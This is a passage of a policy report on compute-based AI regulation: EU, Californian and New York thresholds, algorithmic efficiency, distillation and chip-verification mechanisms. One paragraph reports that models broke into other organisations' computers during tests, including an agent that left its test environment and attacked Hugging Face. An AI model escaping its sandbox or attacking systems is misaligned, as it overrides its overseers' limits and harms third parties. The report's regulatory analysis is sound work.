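The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover below €500 million could be fined more than 3% of it. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

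The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit checks. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

The same month, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how evaluations would work. The European Commission can ask a company for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on. This can include every level of access the company's own employees have, and more. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal the evaluators' activity. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

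These powers go far beyond anything in the American order, but the staff to use them is small. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can also appoint outside experts, but it judges their independence partly by whether they have had contracts with AI companies in the previous year, which may rule out some of the people who know most about testing these models.

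The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitored their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

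The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, but a later cash.ch report, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, names OpenAI and Anthropic in its headline. Both companies' models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests that summer. In the best-known case, described in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

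The compute threshold determined which companies owed safety duties. In both sets of requests, officials then asked mainly about the models' behaviour and security, not training compute. Its defenders said a threshold should work this way. But a request for information comes before any finding that a company broke the law, so these requests show only that the Commission is willing to ask questions.

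### Whether to raise the European threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. It can also add other tests of a model's abilities. Ansari notes that the AI Act has no formula for adjusting the figure automatically, so it stays the same until the Commission changes it.

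In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advised using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly. According to Ansari, they recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the existing threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

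Raising the threshold tenfold would exempt Llama 3.1 405B and other models of GPT-4's generation from the heavier duties. A small evaluation unit would then have fewer models to supervise, and the Commission could still designate a smaller model that worried it. The main drawback is that the rules would be less predictable, since a company that has built a compliance programme for one threshold may find that its rivals no longer need one.

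A single increase would keep the list short only temporarily. The forecast described earlier had 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, at least four times the study's target. If the aim is to supervise only the leading models, the regular review matters more than the choice of 10^26.

### California and New York

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first state bill based on a training threshold of 10^26 operations. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

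Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold. The objection in his veto message applies equally to the new law. However, SB 53 requires much less of developers, so a badly placed threshold does less damage. A company has to publish its safety plans and report serious incidents, but the state does not decide whether the company may release a model.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, in a form closer to SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

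| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Later training | Separate limit for fine-tuning a covered model: 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | Counts towards the total | Counts towards the total |
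| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties |
| Main duties | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, no release if the risk is unreasonable, incident reports within 72 hours | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, registration with a new state office |
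| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the training compute where a violation causes serious harm, and 30% for later violations | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, and $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | None | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 1047's cost test would have made its threshold less certain. If a 10^26 FLOP run cost $70 million, the lower of the earlier estimates, the bill would not have applied to it. As computing got cheaper, the bill would have applied only to ever larger models.

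SB 53 avoids this by dropping the cost test. It also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute total, including when a company starts from someone else's model. So a developer that does much of its training after the initial run can't stay under the threshold by leaving out that later work.

California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes. Unlike the European Commission, it can't change the threshold itself. That makes the threshold more predictable for developers, but the legislature has to pass a new law each time the number goes out of date.

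### What the revenue test adds

SB 53 imposes its basic duties on anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer counts as a "large frontier developer" only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Only large developers face the law's fines of up to $1 million.

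The compute threshold already excludes almost everyone who couldn't afford a safety team, since a company that can spend $100 million on one training run can afford one. The revenue test helps young companies that have raised a lot of money but don't yet sell much. It spares them administrative work while they try to catch up with established rivals, which may have made the law easier for legislators to defend.

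Revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. A research company with several billion dollars of investment and no product could train the most capable model in the world and still not be subject to the heavier rules. The test also uses the previous year's revenue. If a company's revenue grows from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it becomes a large developer only in January 2028, perhaps long after it released the model that produced the revenue.

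Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a large technology company from evading the threshold by putting its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. It still leaves out well-funded laboratories that have no customers. A test based on computing spending would identify those laboratories better, though it would bring back the problem of falling computing prices.

### Federal attempts to override the states

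Illinois legislators also took up frontier AI in SB 315 of 2026. As more states legislate, the companies' argument for one national rule gets stronger. Congress can impose one by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Senators first reduced it to a condition for receiving federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Republican leaders tried and failed to add a similar measure to the defence bill late that year.

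President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework that would override many state rules.

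An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain binding unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. The case for a single national rule is reasonable, because developers release the same model in every state and gain little from preparing separate reports. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. But if Congress overrode the state laws without creating federal duties to replace them, American companies would face a binding training threshold mainly in Europe.

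### One developer under each law

A hypothetical American start-up has $200 million in annual revenue and substantial funding from investors. It plans to use 9 × 10^25 FLOP for its main training run and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a total of 1.2 × 10^26. At the earlier price, this computing would cost about $150 million. The company intends to sell access to the model in Europe, California and New York.

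The European duties come first. The company's compute estimate is 12 times the threshold, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks, before the main run has finished and perhaps before it starts. By the time it releases the model in Europe, the company must have tested the model, assessed and reduced its systemic risks, and secured the weights. These duties apply regardless of the company's revenue, and the maximum fine of €15 million would be a substantial part of its yearly income.

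Under California's law, the reinforcement learning takes the model over the threshold of 10^26 operations. The company has to publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Because its revenue is below $500 million, it doesn't have to publish a safety framework, and the law's civil fines don't apply to it, so the state can do little to enforce the duties it does have.

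New York's requirements to publish a framework and register would not apply either. If the company's revenue reached $700 million the following year, it would have to meet the heavier requirements in both states from the next January, although the model had not changed.

SB 1047 would have treated the start-up more like an established company. The start-up's lawyers might have argued that the main run, at 9 × 10^25 operations, was below the limit and that the bill dealt with later training separately. If that argument failed, the company would have needed a way to shut the model down and an independent audit every year, whatever its revenue. A first violation that caused serious harm could have brought a penalty of up to $15 million, 15 times the maximum for a large developer under SB 53.

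If the company uses the model only for its own research, most of the European duties would not apply, because it has not placed the model on the market. California would still require it to report some incidents, such as a theft of the weights that led to someone's death or injury. Only a large developer would have to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, so a start-up could run a frontier model privately with very little outside scrutiny.

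## Keeping a threshold meaningful as AI gets more efficient

The thresholds in European and American law are fixed numbers of FLOP, but developers get more ability out of each FLOP every year. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and the compute needed for that ability falls to a third each year. After three years a developer would need only:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

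If the requirement falls to a sixth each year instead, the figure is:

10^26 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Both results are below the European threshold of 10^25 and the American one of 10^26. The laws would still cover the largest new models, but no longer every model as capable as the ones legislators had in mind when they set the thresholds.

### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers were measuring AI's efficiency gains before any government had set a threshold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that matching AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, took 25 times less compute by 2018, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5 million-fold increase in "effective compute".

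Estimates for language models are higher and much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of six. They combined 1,324 test results for 179 models into one capability score per model, then fitted this equation:

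C = k × ln F + b

C is the capability score, F is the training compute and k is how much capability extra compute buys. The remainder, b, stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in one generation share a training method. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The annual gain in efficiency is then:

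e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

The result depends heavily on k. Llama 3.1 alone gives a k of about 0.12, meaning that added compute improved models less in that generation. Better algorithms and data must then account for more of the progress, which raises the estimate to 20 times a year. Across the three generations, plausible estimates range from 1 to 50. Twelve Llama models are little evidence for a number that could end up in a law.

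A much higher estimate came out the same month from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each of several capability levels. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 60 a year on a weighted average of the trends, and the median was 16. The author's overall guess was 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

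The gap arises partly because the two studies measured different things. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how much methods had improved at the frontier, so they left out models known to have learned from stronger ones. MIRI measured how fast others catch up by any means. That is more relevant to a regulator who wants to know when models trained below a compute threshold will have a known ability. MIRI reports that Ho and colleagues also tried a method like its own in an appendix and got a median of about 10, so the choice of method seems to explain a good deal of the gap.

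MIRI's higher figure depends heavily on two models, however. At one capability level, the trend is a 30,000-fold efficiency gain per year. The first model to reach that level, xAI's Grok 3, used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, but no discovery made that week explains the difference. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowers the average to 44 but doesn't change the median, so the median is safer to use. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers trained them for the tests.

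Anson Ho returned to the question in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. His best guess was that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold, though he said his guess might change from day to day. The table applies the main estimates to an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP to train.

| Annual gain | Source | FLOP needed after one year | After three years | Time to fall to 10^25 |
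|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Within the 2024 study's range | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10^25 | 10^23 | 12 months |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, average | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The bottom row shows why the fastest rate shouldn't be extended for long. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP in about 13 days, so at that rate anyone with $600 to rent a chip could repeat what had recently been a frontier training run. Still, even at the slowest rate in the table, the training compute needed for a given ability falls from the American threshold to the European one in about two years.

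### DeepSeek-V3 and better methods

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model V3 in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called "mixture of experts". The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion training tokens, so by the usual formula:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta used over 11 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek used for V3, which was released five months later. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates Llama's performance as comparable to V3's or worse.

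DeepSeek's numbers for V3 hold up fairly well, though some people doubted them. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP from the model's published design and concluded that V3 was consistent with earlier scaling laws. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* worked from the hardware instead, and its analysis implies that DeepSeek's chips ran at about 23% of their peak speed, which is low enough to be believable. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse on tests, which Epoch attributed to design improvements that the Llama model lacked.

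V3's training compute was about a third of the European threshold and 3% of the American one. DeepSeek described it as the strongest open base model then available, yet no law based on training compute alone would have singled it out. The European Commission could have designated it individually.

Much of the public debate in 2025 was about a different number, the $5.576 million cost of training DeepSeek's V3 model. That is the cost of the 2.788 million hours of chip time DeepSeek reported, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek's report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes staff pay and the purchase of chips. In September, Heise's *Deepseek-R1* reported a cost of $294,000 for R1, the company's reasoning model. But R1 started from V3's weights, so this amount comes on top of V3's cost.

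The missing research can cost far more than the final run. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about 10% of it on the final training of models it released. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a minority of research computing at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, based on documents the companies published before selling shares.

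These omissions matter more for export controls than for training thresholds. A company needs chips for its failed experiments too, which is consistent with the DeepSeek chief executive's complaint that his problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. A training threshold applies to the finished model, and the Commission's guidelines exclude failed experiments from the total. The right figure for the threshold is therefore 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and the omissions do not remove the law's difficulty with V3.

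### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by distilling an existing model. A new "student" model learns from the stronger "teacher" model's answers, or from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance on language tests with about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

The method works well for reasoning. R1 writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and other developers can train their models on these. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that small models learn better, and with less compute, by copying such steps than by trial and error. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports a similar result, but only for models with up to 14 billion weights.

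Suppose a developer trains a model of that size on a billion tokens of a teacher's reasoning:

6 × (14 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP

Renting the chips would cost about $100. The student model would not gain all of the teacher's abilities, but it could get much better at mathematics or programming without its developer coming near any threshold.

Developers now use distillation inside a single project too. To build its V4 models, DeepSeek trained separate expert models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to learn from all of them, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A regulator would have to decide whether the experts are parent models, whose training compute the European guidelines exclude, or part of making the final model. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the law, since DeepSeek built the experts only to combine them.

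Distillation has a limit that better algorithms lack, because someone must first train the teacher model. If the teacher is above a threshold, its developer has duties, which could include protecting the model from systematic copying. But once the developer publishes the teacher's weights, it can't stop anyone from distilling the model.

### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. Then OpenAI and others found ways to get much more from reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* explains that much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to write out many attempts at each problem.

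Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on later training stays at $2 million. The estimate is rough and varies with the test, but the reinforcement learning can be cheap. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a cost of $530,000 for MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning, which ran for three weeks on 512 H800s.

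OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Yet on Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. A legal threshold set between the two models' compute levels would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

This case is more awkward for defenders of thresholds than DeepSeek-V3. They can accept that a follower matches last year's abilities with less compute, as long as the newest and best models use the most. Here, the company's best model used less compute than its own predecessor.

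The exception may have been temporary. Epoch AI attributes it to pressure from competitors, which left OpenAI no time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Developers were then increasing reinforcement learning compute perhaps tenfold every four months, and Epoch argued that this pace could not last much beyond a year because reinforcement learning would by then take up most of the budget. It expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The European and Californian rules count reinforcement learning compute, so its growth pushes models back towards the thresholds.

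### More computing for each answer

Reasoning models also use more compute after training, because they write thousands of extra tokens before answering. A developer can use even more by having a model produce many answers and choose among them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that makes heavy use of inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured. None of the European or American thresholds he reviews imposes any duty based on inference compute.

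Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show the exchange on a smaller scale. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But MIRI found that it was more expensive to run because it used many more tokens per answer. Some of the measured gain in training efficiency therefore comes from shifting costs from the developer to the user, which MIRI's estimate doesn't adjust for.

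The extra cost gives more protection for some tasks than for others. MIRI cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattack code for about $24 per success, which is too little to deter anyone. Other tasks might require so much inference that only a large data centre could handle them. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a regulator already watching large data centres might then be able to watch this use as well.

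### Whether efficiency also helps the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that gains in efficiency have two effects. More developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can get better performance from the compute it already has (the performance effect). A large investor therefore reaches a new ability first, and by the time a smaller one gets there, the large investor has advanced further. If efficiency gains only helped followers catch up, training compute would soon stop identifying the most capable developers.

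Suppose one company has 10^26 FLOP for a training run and another has 10^24. If efficiency improves tenfold, the first can do what would once have required 10^27 FLOP and the second what would have required 10^25, so the leader still has a hundredfold advantage. But the follower can match the leader's original model once efficiency has improved a hundredfold, even if its compute budget stays the same. That takes about four years if efficiency triples each year and two years if it improves tenfold each year.

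Some evidence suggests that large developers gain more than their share from efficiency improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more as compute increases. The Transformer replaced the LSTM, an older network design, and developers found a better balance between model size and training data. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer was 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates its conclusion to 10^23, which is 100,000 times as much compute.

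Large developers may also be better placed to make such discoveries. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents a review that found the biggest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. But once someone publishes the method, other developers can skip most of the failed experiments, and distillation lets them skip more.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports both effects. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, combined. As the performance effect predicts, the leading American companies also put at least some of their savings into more compute. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year it released a flagship model that needed less training.

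But followers came closer to the leaders than their budgets would suggest, at least on some tests, and access spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* expected any ability that appeared at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Pilz, Heim and Brown seem right that the biggest spenders get an ability first. Regulators therefore have a reason to keep watching those spenders, but they would have less than a year to prepare for everyone else having the same ability.

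### Six ways to respond

Legislators can change the number, or they can attach duties to something other than training compute. The table compares the main options.

| Remedy | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | Efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3 | Cheap distilled models, and anything below the new line as efficiency improves |
| Raise the threshold | The few largest training runs | Capable models trained with less, possibly including a company's best |
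| Index the threshold | Either a fixed ability or a fixed share of developers, depending on the index | Models that depart from the average trend |
| Test capabilities | Dangerous abilities, whatever the model's size | Models nobody submits, and abilities the tests fail to bring out |
| Put duties on large firms | Leading developers, however they divide their compute | Small firms and individuals who copy the leaders |
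| Put duties on inference | Heavy use through cloud companies | Models people run on their own hardware |

A regulator who wants to supervise only the ten or twenty leading models has to raise the threshold as training runs grow, which was the reasoning behind the proposal to move the European threshold to 10^26. But a regulator who wants to supervise any model with a particular ability has to lower the threshold as efficiency gains let developers reach that ability with less compute, so a single threshold can't serve both aims for long.

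*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes the second aim to its conclusion. It proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal. If an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, a 10^22 run takes about 6,900 chip-hours and costs about $12,500, so a good deal of university research would need approval.

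The treaty would also require any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, to be in a monitored facility. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, but after a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency they could train an equally capable model in six months. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms as well. This follows from their aim, and it shows that a falling threshold eventually requires governments to control ideas, which compute governance was supposed to make unnecessary.

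Indexing the threshold would spare legislators from reopening the law every year, but they would have to agree on an index. If they lowered a 10^26 threshold in line with efficiency, two years of threefold annual progress would take it to 1.1 × 10^25, and two years at MIRI's median rate would take it to 3.9 × 10^23, which is 28 times lower. They could instead index it to the training compute of the largest runs, which is easier to measure than efficiency. The International AI Safety Report puts growth in that compute at about five times a year, which would raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^27 in three years. That index would keep the list of supervised models short, but it would exclude developers a year or two behind the leaders.

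Capability tests measure dangerous capabilities directly. They would have ranked GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, and they apply to a distilled model as easily as to any other. The tester has to decide how much inference to allow, since a model that fails a task on one attempt may succeed on the hundredth. Someone also has to choose which models to test, so a compute threshold would still be useful as a first filter, as Ansari concludes.

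Testing a model after it is trained is too late for anyone who thinks it should never exist. Barnett notes that the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Only a limit that applies before training would help with risks of this kind, and it would need a wide margin for error.

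Duties on large firms would deal best with the GPT-5 problem. A legislature could regulate any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on research computing. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, so it would have qualified however it divided the money between experiments and final training runs. Unlike the revenue tests in California and New York, this rule would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell. The rule would do little about a small company that distils a dangerous ability from a published model, so it works better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one.

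Duties on inference would fall on the companies that run models for customers. Ansari reviews twenty ways of monitoring, checking or limiting inference and finds that cloud and AI companies already operate the basic technology for fifteen. Identifying customers is harder for inference than for training, because a provider handles a constant stream of small automated requests instead of a few large contracts. Inspecting those requests would also intrude much more on users' privacy. Ansari judges that none of the twenty would be adequate against a government that ran the models itself, and controls at a cloud company don't reach someone who has downloaded the weights.

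## Checking compliance through chips, registries and inspection of training runs

European and American laws on large models rely on developers to report their own training compute, and a company that exports AI chips often has to trust the buyer's account of where they will end up. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS had "no reliable way" to know where chips go after the initial export (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Some early proposals would have replaced much of this trust with technical checks, but by late 2026 governments had adopted almost none of them.

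In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended more work on secure enclaves, sealed-off parts of a processor that protect code and data even from the machine's owner. An enclave can also produce a signed statement of which program it ran. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, also looked at enforcement. Ansari describes one design from this literature in which a small co-processor holds a licence that a regulator must keep renewing, and the chip slows down or stops if the licence lapses.

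Nvidia has already built a secure enclave into the H100, mainly for companies that share cloud hardware and want to keep their data private. Governments could adapt it for compliance checks, but Nvidia did not design it to withstand a physical attack by the chip's owner, the party a regulator would be checking.

The table gives Ansari's ratings, from a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, for the main proposals.

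| Mechanism | What it would establish | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who is responsible for each chip | Unique identities and reports of every transfer | Near-term |
| Location check by signal timing | That a chip is within some distance of a known server | Chip software and trusted servers | Near-term in software; a tamper-resistant hardware version needs research |
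| Limits on linking chips | That chips cannot form a large cluster without permission | New chip designs, or limits on data-centre networks | Speculative on the chip; near-term for outside networks |
| Consent of several parties | That no one party can start a large run alone | Secure processors, shared keys and an agreement on who holds them | Speculative |
| Logs of training snapshots | That chips did the training their owner declared | New firmware, inspectors and a computer both sides trust | Needs research |
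| Physical inspection | Which chips are at a site on the day of the visit | Inspectors and a right of entry | Usable now |

### A register of chips

A government would set up a registry by requiring manufacturers to give each AI chip a unique identifier and record its first owner. Each later seller would report the buyer and destination, and owners would report any chips they scrapped. Inspectors would visit a sample of sites and compare the chips there with the record. If a company is recorded as owning 5,000 chips but can show only 4,000, it would have to explain where the rest went.

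*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. A registry would be easier to run for new chips than for older ones, because so few factories make them. The paper cites a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It had identified the buildings housing only about 15%, though it was looking only for large sites. For most existing chips, a registry would depend on owners reporting them.

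A registry also needs a reliable way to link each record to the physical chip. Tiny manufacturing differences could serve as a chip's fingerprint, but Ansari reports that this method needs more research.

### Timing a chip's reply

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a fresh challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that only it holds, which proves which chip answered, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The chip can't be further away than light could have travelled in half that time:

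distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 4 milliseconds:

300,000 km/s × 0.004 s ÷ 2 = 600 km

The chip is therefore within 600 kilometres. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometres away, would have taken at least about 17 milliseconds to reply.

A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested or the cable may take an indirect route. Officials would need servers fairly close to the data centres they were checking, and they should treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to investigate. The check also works only if the key has stayed inside the chip.

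*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that timing checks are much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. They are precise enough for most export enforcement, which requires knowing only the country a chip is in. GPS signals also do not pass easily through data centre walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

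Cost estimates vary with the number of servers. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for several dozen servers. Transformer reports an estimate of about $25,000 a year per server, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers. Even the highest figure would buy only about 200 smuggled AI chips at the $60,000 each assumed earlier.

Researchers at CSET compared timing checks with GPS, estimates based on network connections, inventory software, and inspections in person, by video and by mail. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timing checks and in-person visits met all four conditions. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and visits did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timing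 checks in any of them. Feldgoise still recommended visits for following up suspicious results, and said that timing checks had serious limitations.

### Limits on clusters and shared control

A large training run needs fast connections between chips, so a government could let chips communicate quickly only within an approved group. Ansari describes a proposal to limit a chip's communication outside its group to less than 1 gigabyte a second, compared with 900 for the H100. The proposal grew out of a BIS request for comment.

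The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Sending them once over a single connection would take 0.9 seconds at the H100's speed and 13.5 minutes at the proposed limit. Real systems divide the traffic among many connections, but training repeats such exchanges constantly, so a 900-fold reduction in speed would still be severe.

The limit could leave small jobs alone, and it would not require anyone to look at a customer's data. Its long-term value is doubtful because researchers are learning to train with less communication. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents at ordinary internet speeds, though nobody has yet shown that these methods work at the frontier. There is also no published analysis identifying a speed limit that would block frontier training and spare legitimate scientific computing.

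Another proposal would require several parties, such as a developer, its government and an international body, to consent to large training runs. Each party would hold a secret key for signing permits. Before a run began, the chips would check that every required party had signed its permit, just as some nuclear procedures require two people to act together.

A permit for a certain number of FLOP needs a meter to enforce it. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and they can be reached through the chip's ordinary firmware. One alternative design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with its own allowance and about 40,000 transistors:

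10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

The block would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The chip has room for it, though Ansari doubts that so small a block leaves enough space for protection against attack. Shared control also raises questions beyond circuit design, such as who chooses the signatories and what happens to a training run when one of them fails to respond.

### Checking a declared training run

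Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way for an inspector to check what a model was trained on and whether a developer's FLOP figure is true, which none of the mechanisms so far would allow. It builds on earlier work on "proof of learning", in which a developer keeps enough evidence of a training run for someone else to repeat parts of it.

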